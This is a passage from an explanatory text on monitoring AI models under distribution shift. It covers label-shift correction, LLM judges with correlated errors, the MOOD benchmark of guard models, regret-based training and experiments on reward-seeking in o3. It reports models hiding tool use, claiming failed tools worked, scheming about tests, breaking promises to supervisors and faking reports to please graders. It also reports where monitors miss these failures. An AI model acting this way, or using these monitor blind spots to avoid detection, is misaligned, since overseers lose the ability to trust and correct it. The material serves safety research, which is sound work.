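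The true share isn't 5%, because the classifier makes mistakes. But labelled training data show how often it makes each kind. The confusion matrix records how often the classifier gives each prediction when a particular answer is right. Suppose it detects 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly reports pneumonia in 0.04% of other patients, which together produce the 0.1% in training. If s is the share of patients who have pneumonia in January, then

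0.05 = 0.6 · s + 0.0004 · (1 − s)

and s is about 0.083. So 8.3% of patients have pneumonia, and the classifier misses two in five of them. Its error rate has risen from 0.08% to about 3.3%, and the operator has worked this out without a single new diagnosis.

With more than two answers, there is one such equation for each prediction:

P′(prediction) = Σ P(prediction|Y) · P′(Y)

where the sum runs over the possible right answers and P′ again stands for deployment. The operator observes the left-hand side, knows P(prediction|Y) from training and solves for P′(Y). Lipton and colleagues need three assumptions:

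- The change is a prior-probability shift, so pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did before.
- Every answer that is right in deployment was also right for some of the training data.
- The predictions distinguish the answers well enough for the equations to have only one solution.

Under these assumptions, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the frequencies of the right answers change. An operator can therefore test for a shift in the predictions instead of the images. Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits after removing half of the fives from the training data. Their test was more powerful than a kernel test on the images, and it improved as they trained the classifier further.

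A learned proxy can easily violate the assumptions. The CoinRun agent goes right whatever the correct answer is, so its equation is 1 = 1 · s + 1 · (1 − s), which is true for every s. The spam filter from the section on types of shift satisfies the third assumption but may violate the first. When it flags 32% of emails, the equation gives a spam share of 20%. That is correct under prior-probability shift, but under covariate shift the true share is 39%.

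Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check. The operator reweights the training inputs to match the estimated frequencies and compares the result with the deployment inputs. A clear mismatch disproves prior-probability shift, but a match doesn't prove it, since in the spam example exactly 32% of the reweighted emails contain the word under either explanation.

Even a valid correction can leave many requests unanswered. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are likely enough to be right. In one test, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

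*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes reproducing an observed shift in older, labelled data, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data pipeline. In experiments with simulated faults, this separation generally improved estimates of the model's current performance. But the labels come from the older data, so the estimates still depend on the old labelling rule.

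### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, estimates a classifier's error rate without first working out the frequencies of the right answers:

1. The operator measures the error rate on labelled data from the training distribution that the classifier hasn't seen. Say it is 8%.
2. The operator finds the threshold that puts 8% of these inputs below it, ranked by the classifier's confidence. Say this is a confidence of 0.7.
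3. In deployment, the share of inputs with a confidence below 0.7 is the estimated error rate. If that share is 23%, the estimate is 23%.

The threshold doesn't have to identify the wrong answers. It only has to get their number right.

Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best version of their method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. When familiar categories contained kinds of object that had not occurred in training, the average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points on four datasets, though this was still better than the alternatives. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also uses a fixed threshold, but applies it to a score that combines the predictions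 of two models.

A simple mathematical model in Garg and colleagues' paper helps explain when the method fails on proxies. In the model, a classifier receives one feature that always indicates the right answer and a spurious one that merely tends to agree with that answer in training. Garg and colleagues prove that the method estimates accuracy correctly, however much the spurious correlation changes, as long as the classifier gives the reliable feature some positive weight. When the two features favour different answers, the classifier's confidence falls, so more conflicts produce more low scores.

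Monitoring a classifier's confidence is most useful when the classifier relies on both a spurious feature and the intended one, because the two can conflict. A classifier that relies only on the spurious feature has no such conflict, and its confidence is the same for every input. If the spurious feature is right 95% of the time in training and 5% in deployment, the error rate rises from 5% to 95% with no change in confidence, so monitoring confidence can't detect the failure.

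### A normal mix of confident mistakes

Both methods fail in the CoinRun variant with the painted arrow, where the agent keeps following the arrow after it has stopped pointing reliably to the coin. The agent still goes left half the time, as it did in training, and it can be just as confident because the arrow is still as clear.

The equations from Lipton and colleagues accurately show that left is still the correct answer as often as right. But the confusion matrix from training records no mistakes by the agent, so the operator would calculate an error rate of 0. Average thresholded confidence gives the same estimate, although the agent goes the wrong way in half of the levels.

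Likewise, the real CoinRun agent's uncertainty about its actions had nearly the same distribution with the coin moved as in training.

An alarm based on the mix of actions can flag the agent with the intended goal rather than the one that misgeneralised. When the coin moves in the original CoinRun test, an agent that pursues it has to change its behaviour, for example by stopping or turning back, so its actions become less like those in training, while an agent that only runs right acts as before.

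### When the model changes

If the operator updates the model, its outputs can change while the inputs stay the same, so output statistics can reveal changes that input monitoring can't.

Suppose an assistant approves 12% of refund requests before an update and 19% after it, while customers send the same kinds of requests. An input monitor has no change to detect, but an output monitor that compares 1,000 decisions from before the update with 1,000 from after it can show that the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

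The operator can find out which version is better by running both on the same stored requests and reading the ones on which they differ. The increase of seven percentage points might consist of 10% of requests that only the new version approves, minus 3% that only the old version approves, so an operator who watched only the totals would underestimate how many decisions changed.

Sometimes a simple statistic is enough. For example, counting answers by language could have revealed the Russian answers from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Other changes, such as the harmful answers in emergent misalignment, are harder to count because someone has to judge what the answers say.

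### Judges as a source of estimated labels

Reading every answer would take too many people, so operators often use another model to check them. A guard model is a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, usually after training on labelled examples. A language model can also judge outputs by following written instructions. Both methods give the operator an estimated label for each output.

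Judging outputs gets around the impossibility theorems only if the judge has information that the training data lack. Suppose a judge for CoinRun learns from training levels, in which every successful run ended on the right. "The agent ran right" then fits its examples as well as "the agent got the coin" does, and the judge may approve of the agent's mistakes. A judge whose instructions mention the coin doesn't have this problem, because the designers have told it what they want.

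Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for a judge's mistakes in the same way as Lipton and colleagues correct for a classifier's. Let a be the true share of correct answers. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, then

share the judge accepts = 0.9 · a + 0.3 · (1 − a)

A model that is right 30% of the time gets a score of 48% from the judge. The operator can estimate the judge's error rates from some answers labelled by people, then reverse the calculation to recover the 30%.

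Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. That assumption is doubtful in a new situation. Suppose the judge misses the new fault and accepts 90% of wrong answers as well as 90% of correct ones. It then accepts 90% of all answers, and the corrected accuracy is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.6, or 100%, even if every answer is wrong.

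### What a judge has to be told

Many faults depend on how an answer relates to something outside it. For instance, an answer is sycophantic if it defers to the user's opinion instead of the truth, and a judge who doesn't know the truth may be unable to tell which it does. Guo, Deng and colleagues tested how much such context helps in *Just Ask Jev* (2026). Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of written judgments. They applied it to 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, from prompt injection to reward hacking.

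Jev's score is the chance that it ranks a random failure above a random acceptable case, so guessing would score 0.5. With one general question per benchmark, the median score was 0.886. Rewording the question for each benchmark added only 0.006. But on one test of sycophancy, giving Jev the true answer raised its score from 0.540 to 0.941.

That jump overstates the benefit of the extra information. The test's official label recorded whether the answer was correct, so the extra information almost revealed the label to Jev. When the researchers instead labelled an answer as sycophantic if it had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same information lowered the score from 0.712 to 0.288. Context that a deployed monitor could realistically have, such as the target model's instructions, clearly helped on only one of seven benchmarks.

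Guo and colleagues also tried to adjust Jev's probabilities to each benchmark's share of failures without using labels, assuming a prior-probability shift. This made Jev's decisions worse. A threshold fitted to ten labelled examples generally improved the decisions, but not on the benchmarks with the most reliable labels.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it monitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would agree a third of the time. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. When the study used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overestimated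 the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for n equally correlated judges gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · 0.21)

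For ten judges this is about 3.5, and it never exceeds 4.8 however many judges an operator adds. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident grading errors. Some of this agreement may reflect unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human raters, and the data could not separate these causes from shared training.

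A judge trained on known faults may still miss others. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, fine-tuned a small language model on 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and acceptable behaviour. The examples included insecure code and sycophancy but not specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task. The judge no longer missed any insecure code in the test, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 70%, and to 86% when the researchers trained it on the code examples alone.

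The 70% is partly because the judge had become less likely to flag anything, as its false alarms on the same kind of task also fell, from 35% to 7%. The judge trained only on code also raised fewer false alarms, at 6%, but it was barely more likely to flag gaming than acceptable code. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off across 22 models without this training, in which those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms.

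### The MOOD benchmark

If a judge is unreliable on new kinds of failure, adding a detector that flags anything unfamiliar might help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test this.

Developers have already trained existing guard models on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use as tests. A language-model judge flagged few examples of these failures in the training set, usually under 1%, and most of those were flagged by mistake. The guard models started from ordinary pretrained language models, whose general training text may have included such failures,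 but without labels marking them as unsafe.

Four of the test sets have unusual prompts:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user gets around the assistant's safety training with a specially designed prompt.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a tool exists, or that a tool worked when it returned an error.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant uses a tool, for example to send private data to someone else, and conceals this.
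- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws. The examples come from the research on emergent misalignment.

The other three combine ordinary prompts with unusual responses:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and it plans for a malicious outcome later.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant praises and reinforces whatever the user believes.
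- **Controlling:** the assistant tries to direct the user's life. The model for this was a Bing chatbot that told a reporter to leave his wife.

A monitor that reads only prompts has nothing to detect in these three, because the prompts come from the same distribution as in training. Feng and colleagues' monitors read whole conversations.

They added two detectors of unfamiliar conversations to the guard model. One trains a language model on safe conversations and measures its perplexity, which is high when the words of a new conversation are hard to predict. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on the new conversation and those on safe training conversations. The combined score is

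guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, the monitors caught the following shares of failures:

| Failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
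| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. For the seven new kinds of failure alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%.

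With both detectors, the monitor caught on average 67% of the failures with ordinary prompts but only 18% of those with unusual prompts, nearly all of which were jailbreaks. An unusual prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag the conversation. Sycophantic and controlling responses produced activations much like those of familiar conversations, which may be why the guard model already caught many of them.

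The rows near zero are the most relevant to goal misgeneralisation. In one example, a user asks the assistant to add an item to a to-do list, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says that it has added the item. Function calls always succeeded in the training set, and the conversations containing them were labelled safe. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model learned to treat all function calls as safe, which would mean that the monitor had learned a proxy.

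The detectors had trouble with the same cases. Only a few words in such a conversation are unusual, so they hardly affect the average perplexity. The distance between activations, used without perplexity, did slightly better, detecting 2.7% of cases with missing tools, 8.5% with hidden tool use and 1.8% with insecure code.

### The case for making such detectors standard

Feng and colleagues argue that detectors of unfamiliar inputs should be a standard part of monitoring. Developers can't foresee every failure, and a guard model is least reliable on the ones they haven't foreseen. A detector also uses less compute than a much larger guard model. On the benchmark, a Qwen2.5 guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors caught an average of 36.7% of failures, while one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors caught 36.0%.

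More varied training data did not reliably solve the problem. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven new failures and tested them on the seventh. They compared each result with that of a group of guard models, each trained on just one of the other failures, to separate the benefit of variety from the effect of similarity between two test sets. Combining the data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference for most of the other failures.

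These are good reasons to add a detector, but the results are too weak to justify relying on one. Even with both detectors, the monitor missed about 61% of the new failures on average. The benefit also varied between models. For the largest Gemma model, the reported average rose only from 40.4% to 40.8%, possibly because the researchers had not adjusted its training to its size. With a stricter limit of 0.5% false alarms, the mid-sized Gemma model gained less than two percentage points.

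*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that monitors should be judged by how well they reject wrong predictions rather than how well they recognise unfamiliar data. MOOD's test of harmless conversations shows the difference. Feng and colleagues translated 500 of them into Swahili, which was absent from the guard model's training set. The guard model alone flagged none. It flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the activation detector.

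The limit of 1% false alarms applies only to familiar conversations, so it doesn't count false alarms on unfamiliar ones. Suppose 1% of an operator's harmless conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. A monitor with both detectors flags nearly all of those and 1% of the rest, or about 2% in total. If the operator removes the detectors and sets the guard model to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model catches 44.1% of failures, almost as many as the 45.7% caught with both detectors.

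Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless but unfamiliar conversations to the detector's reference data. After they added just 20 Swahili conversations, the activation detector's false alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it caught as many failures as before. This fix takes little data, but somebody first has to notice the pattern and confirm that the conversations are harmless. It could also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar to the detector. MOOD contains none, so it doesn't test whether the monitor would still catch them.

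## Labels, designed tests and assumptions

Adding Swahili conversations to a detector's reference data was safe only because somebody had confirmed that the conversations were harmless. Every monitor without deployment labels needs such outside information to distinguish a harmful shift from a harmless one. An operator can supply this information by checking some of the model's behaviour in deployment, building inputs on which the intended goal and a proxy require different actions, or assuming something about how deployment relates to training.

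### Checking a random sample

Suppose the operator picks deployment cases at random, and someone judges correctly whether the model did the right thing in each. If the model is wrong in a share d of all cases, the same calculation as for rare inputs gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d) ≈ 3/d

| Error rate | Checked cases needed | Time at one minute per case |
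| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (Case A) | 4 | 4 minutes |
| 50% (Case B) | 5 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 5,000 hours |

These numbers don't depend on the type of shift. In Case B, an input monitor has nothing to detect, but five correctly checked levels will probably include one in which the agent should have stopped. Rare errors take many more labels to find. The labelling in the last row would take about two and a half years of full-time work.

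One error is weak evidence of a change if the model has always made a few. The operator needs about 170 cases to distinguish an error rate of 5% from the usual 1%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change. Distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 1,550 cases.

An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a failure in one kind of case. Han and colleagues, who study classifiers that return lists of plausible answers, use labelled deployment cases to set a separate threshold for each answer. To set a useful threshold for each of K answers, their procedure needs at least

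ln(δ/2K) / ln(1 − α)

cases of each, where α is the tolerated share of misses and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. With 60 answers, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 74 cases per answer, or 4,440 in total. With fewer cases of some answer, the procedure has to include that answer in every list. If an answer is right only once in 1,000 cases, the operator has to check about 74,000 random cases to collect 74 examples of it. A rare situation in which a proxy fails poses the same problem.

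An input monitor can reduce the number of checks needed by selecting which cases to check. Suppose the model errs once in 10,000 cases, and the monitor flags 5% of all inputs, including half of those on which the model errs. Errors then make up one in 1,000 flagged cases, so finding the same number of errors takes about 3,000 checks instead of 30,000. But if the monitor never flags the inputs on which the model errs, checking only flagged cases will never reveal the problem, so it makes sense to reserve some checks for randomly chosen cases.

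### Late and wrong labels

In some fields, the right answers eventually become known without extra labelling. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A fraud model that screens 10,000 payments a day would make between 300,000 and 1.8 million decisions during that delay.

The labels that arrive may also be a biased sample. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If its model rejects reliable people because of a proxy such as their postcode, the repayment records contain no evidence of those mistakes.

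Human checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a checker misses 20% of the model's errors and wrongly objects to 2% of its correct actions. If the model errs in 1% of cases, the checker objects in 2.78% of cases, compared with 2% for a perfect model. Telling these rates apart takes about 4,100 cases. If a more careful person reviews every objection and judges it correctly, about 370 cases are enough to find an error.

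More checks don't help if the checker shares the fault that misled the model. In the example where raters prefer confident but wrong answers on 8% of questions, the same raters would find no errors in deployment. In Case B, a checker who sees only the screen would approve every run to the right. The checker has to know about the hidden condition or be able to look it up.

### Inputs that separate the goal from a proxy

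Most random checks fall on cases where the goal and the proxy lead to the same behaviour. Designers who suspect a particular proxy can do better by building cases where the two lead to different behaviour. For CoinRun, a few levels with the coin in the middle would reveal the problem before deployment.

Designers can also train on such levels. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents while varying the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. Goal generalisation improved greatly when the share was only 2%, and larger shares helped further. In those levels, an agent that only runs right usually misses the reward, so training favours agents that go for the coin.

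It can take much more variation to remove a proxy. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the cheese was at first always in the upper right corner. They then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with the cheese in random places, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

An agent may also learn the proxy first and the intended goal later. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a uniformly random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. It went directly to the cheese only in a third phase. Developers who stopped training during the second phase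 would have had an agent with the wrong goal, even though many training levels separated the proxy from the intended goal.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

If separating levels are rare, designers can concentrate training on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to do this without knowing the proxy in advance. It uses regret, the difference between the best expected reward achievable in a level and the current policy's expected reward.

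Ordinary training finds a policy whose average reward over a fixed mix of levels is within ε of the maximum. As the section on types of shift explained, this policy may pursue the proxy if the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, because a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and so at most α on average.

Minimax expected regret instead looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

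minimise over policies: the largest regret in any level

If the agent observes everything relevant about a level, a perfect policy has a regret of 0 in every level, so a policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε in each. Its average loss is therefore at most ε for any mix of levels. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, ordinary training may return a policy that loses more than half of the possible reward in deployment, while minimax training must return one that loses at most 0.01.

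This guarantee weakens when the agent can't observe the relevant condition. In Case B, the levels look the same whether the agent should go right or stop. An agent that goes right with probability q has a regret of 1 − q in levels where it should go right and q in levels where it should stop, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for this unavoidable regret in their version of the theorem for partly observed levels.

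They tested the idea in three small grid worlds, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying training mix, as well as with none and with only such levels. Under ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents needed the following shares to generalise well:

| Grid world | Proxy | Distinguishing levels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
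| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys usually scarcer than chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Two regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly, and ACCEL also edits stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner maze, both methods generalised well when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mix. When a graph algorithm calculated the best possible reward for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three grid worlds, even at 0.001%.

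Such an exact calculation usually isn't available. A more practical estimate uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in a level, but this can be far too low. In the test levels with many keys and few chests, agents rarely achieved a high reward by chance, so the estimate made these levels look less important than they were. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in that grid world.

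The search must also be able to reach levels that expose the proxy. When the training mix had no such levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create them. Searching for levels with the lowest reward instead of the highest regret is a poor substitute, because an unsolvable level gives every policy a low reward and so provides no reason to prefer one that pursues the intended goal.

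Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train on separating levels and that the reward there favours the intended goal. A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached some cheese, but reliably rewarding an honest answer or well-written code is harder. If the reward is wrong in the separating cases, more training on them can reinforce the wrong goal.

### Pleasing the grader

For a language model, the reward often comes from a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. The model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is a proxy for the intended behaviour, and the two match wherever the grader is right. Where the grader is wrong, training rewards the proxy and penalises the intended behaviour, so adding those cases to training makes the problem worse.

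Minimax training doesn't solve this either. If developers calculate regret from the grader's scores, the theorem guarantees a model that satisfies the grader in every case, including cases where the grader is wrong.

Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A game agent can exploit its reward by driving a boat in circles without any concept of reward. Conversely, a coding model might consider faking test results but refrain because it expects a grader to notice. It then behaves as intended, but its reason for doing so may no longer apply when it believes nobody is checking.

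A reward-seeking model can fail because of a bad reward, because of goal misgeneralisation, or in both ways. If it exploits a flaw that the grader already had in training, the failure comes from a bad reward. If the grader was right throughout training and the model misbehaves in deployment because it believes that nobody is grading it, the failure is goal misgeneralisation.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate reward-seeking from the intended goal by changing what models believe instead of what is in their prompts:

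1. They generated documents, such as news articles and academic papers, which claimed that the grader preferred one coding style and that another authority preferred the opposite. A second set of documents reversed the preferences. The authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each used a given style.

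If f is the style, then

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the other authority prefers it

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues used choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later, they tested a choice between honesty and completing a task.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), shows why it was sensible to leave the preferences out of the prompt. Models can recognise a prompt that includes them as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

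The contrast between two authorities was also necessary. In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might infer that the users share the grader's preferences.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. This trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

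In the honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The models broke their promises at the following rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

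The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested only that condition might have concluded that training had made it more honest. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. An input monitor couldn't detect the difference in either test, because both copies received the same prompts.

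To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in grading. That version's grader gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap increased far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to exploit such flaws less thoroughly.

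The main results cover coding and a few related honesty tests, so they don't show how strongly a model seeks reward in other settings. The added documents may also affect behaviour in other ways. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This is evidence that such training doesn't always make models seek reward, though it doesn't refute the result for o3.

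### When more variety favours the proxy

Varied training discourages the rule "move right" because the rule fails in some levels. But pleasing the grader can earn a full reward in every training environment, so more diverse reinforcement learning may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as *Physics of RL* hypothesises.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. If developers spread 100,000 training episodes over ten environments, the model gets 10,000 episodes to learn the habits that work in each one. If they spread them over 10,000 environments, it gets only ten for each. But a general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, can benefit from all 100,000 episodes in both cases.

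The hypothesis rests on a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

A trait can also spread without being useful in itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the available actions displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

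These arguments are consistent with the CoinRun result, where randomly placed coins helped because the reward in those levels favoured the intended goal over the proxy. Adding a thousand coding environments with accurate graders may not favour the intended goal over reward-seeking. However, the o3 experiments don't directly test the hypothesis about variety, because they compare different amounts of training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

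### Guarantees that replace labels with assumptions

An assumption can replace deployment labels if it rules out enough of the labelling rules that fit the training data. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a guarantee even when training and deployment inputs don't overlap. It assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The classifier also receives unlabelled deployment inputs and may decline to answer.

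With high probability, such a classifier answers wrongly on at most a share ε of deployment inputs and declines at most a share ε of training inputs. It follows that

share declined in deployment ≤ ε + TV(P, P′)

where P and P′ are the training and deployment input distributions. The classifier can therefore avoid mistakes on unfamiliar inputs by declining them, but it may have to decline most of its work after a large shift.

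Kalai and Kanade's algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and groups the inputs by its answers. Within each group, it looks for deployment inputs that rules from the known class can clearly distinguish from training inputs, and declines to classify any it finds. It differs from a general anomaly detector in using the class of possible rules to determine which differences matter.

The number of errors the delivery robot makes can depend heavily on the class of rules its designers assume. Suppose they assume that customers want the front door up to some house number and the back door beyond it. If customers at every odd-numbered house from 1 to 1,999 want the front door, the only even-numbered house still in doubt is number 2,000. The robot can decline that house and deliver to the front door of the other 999 even-numbered houses. But if customers at every even-numbered house actually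 want the back door, the true rule is outside the assumed class and the robot is wrong 999 times.

In CoinRun, a class that contains both "go right" and "get the coin" would make the agent decline levels where these goals conflict. If the designers included only rules about direction, the agent could confidently run past the coin.

Testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests the whole sample instead of declining individual inputs. Han and colleagues note that it provides guarantees when the training and deployment samples pass a test designed for the problem. The test must normally pass if the two input distributions are the same, so guaranteeing a low deployment error also requires that some rule in the chosen class fits both settings well.

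A refund assistant that learned "60 days" as a proxy for "apply the current policy" would break that assumption after the shop shortened the refund period to 30 days. If requests look the same as before, the test still passes, although the assistant now gets a quarter of them wrong. No rule based only on the request fits both policies.

Amoukou and colleagues (2024) try to detect harmful shifts by estimating the model's errors. According to Solozobov, they train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong and monitor those predictions. The predictions indicate harm only if they remain reliable enough after the shift. When they do, the operator can ignore many harmless changes that would trigger an ordinary input monitor.

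This method would probably fail on the original CoinRun agent. In training, the agent's few failures came from enemies and obstacles, so the error estimator could learn to predict those failures. But it would have no examples of the agent missing a coin because the agent ran to the right. If deployment levels had the usual enemies and obstacles but the coin had moved, the estimated error rate could stay almost the same.

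In 2025, Prinster and colleagues introduced weighted conformal test martingales, which extend the betting monitors from the first section. According to Solozobov, they adapt to mild covariate shifts and detect harmful shifts, which they diagnose as either concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts. Diagnosing concept shift requires correct labels from deployment.

The weights correct for changes in how often each kind of input appears. If a kind of input becomes ten times as common, each old example of it counts ten times as much. This correction works only if the old inputs cover the new ones and the weights are accurate. If the labelling rule also stays the same, the method limits the probability of a false alarm.

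That guarantee doesn't mean that the model is performing well. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs the wrong way whenever the coin is on the left, which happens in 1% of reference levels and 40% of deployment levels. The weights make those reference levels count 40 times as much, which fully accounts for the agent's new mistakes. The monitor can therefore adapt to the shift without raising an alarm, while the agent's error rate rises from 1% to 40%.

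The operator could still find the problem by using the same weights to estimate the error rate. Among 1,000 labelled reference levels, about ten would have the coin on the left, and weighting the errors on those levels would give an estimated error rate of about 40%. This needs no deployment labels, but the estimate depends on those ten levels and on the labelling rule staying the same. If the reference set had no levels with the coin on the left, the operator would have no such errors to reweight.
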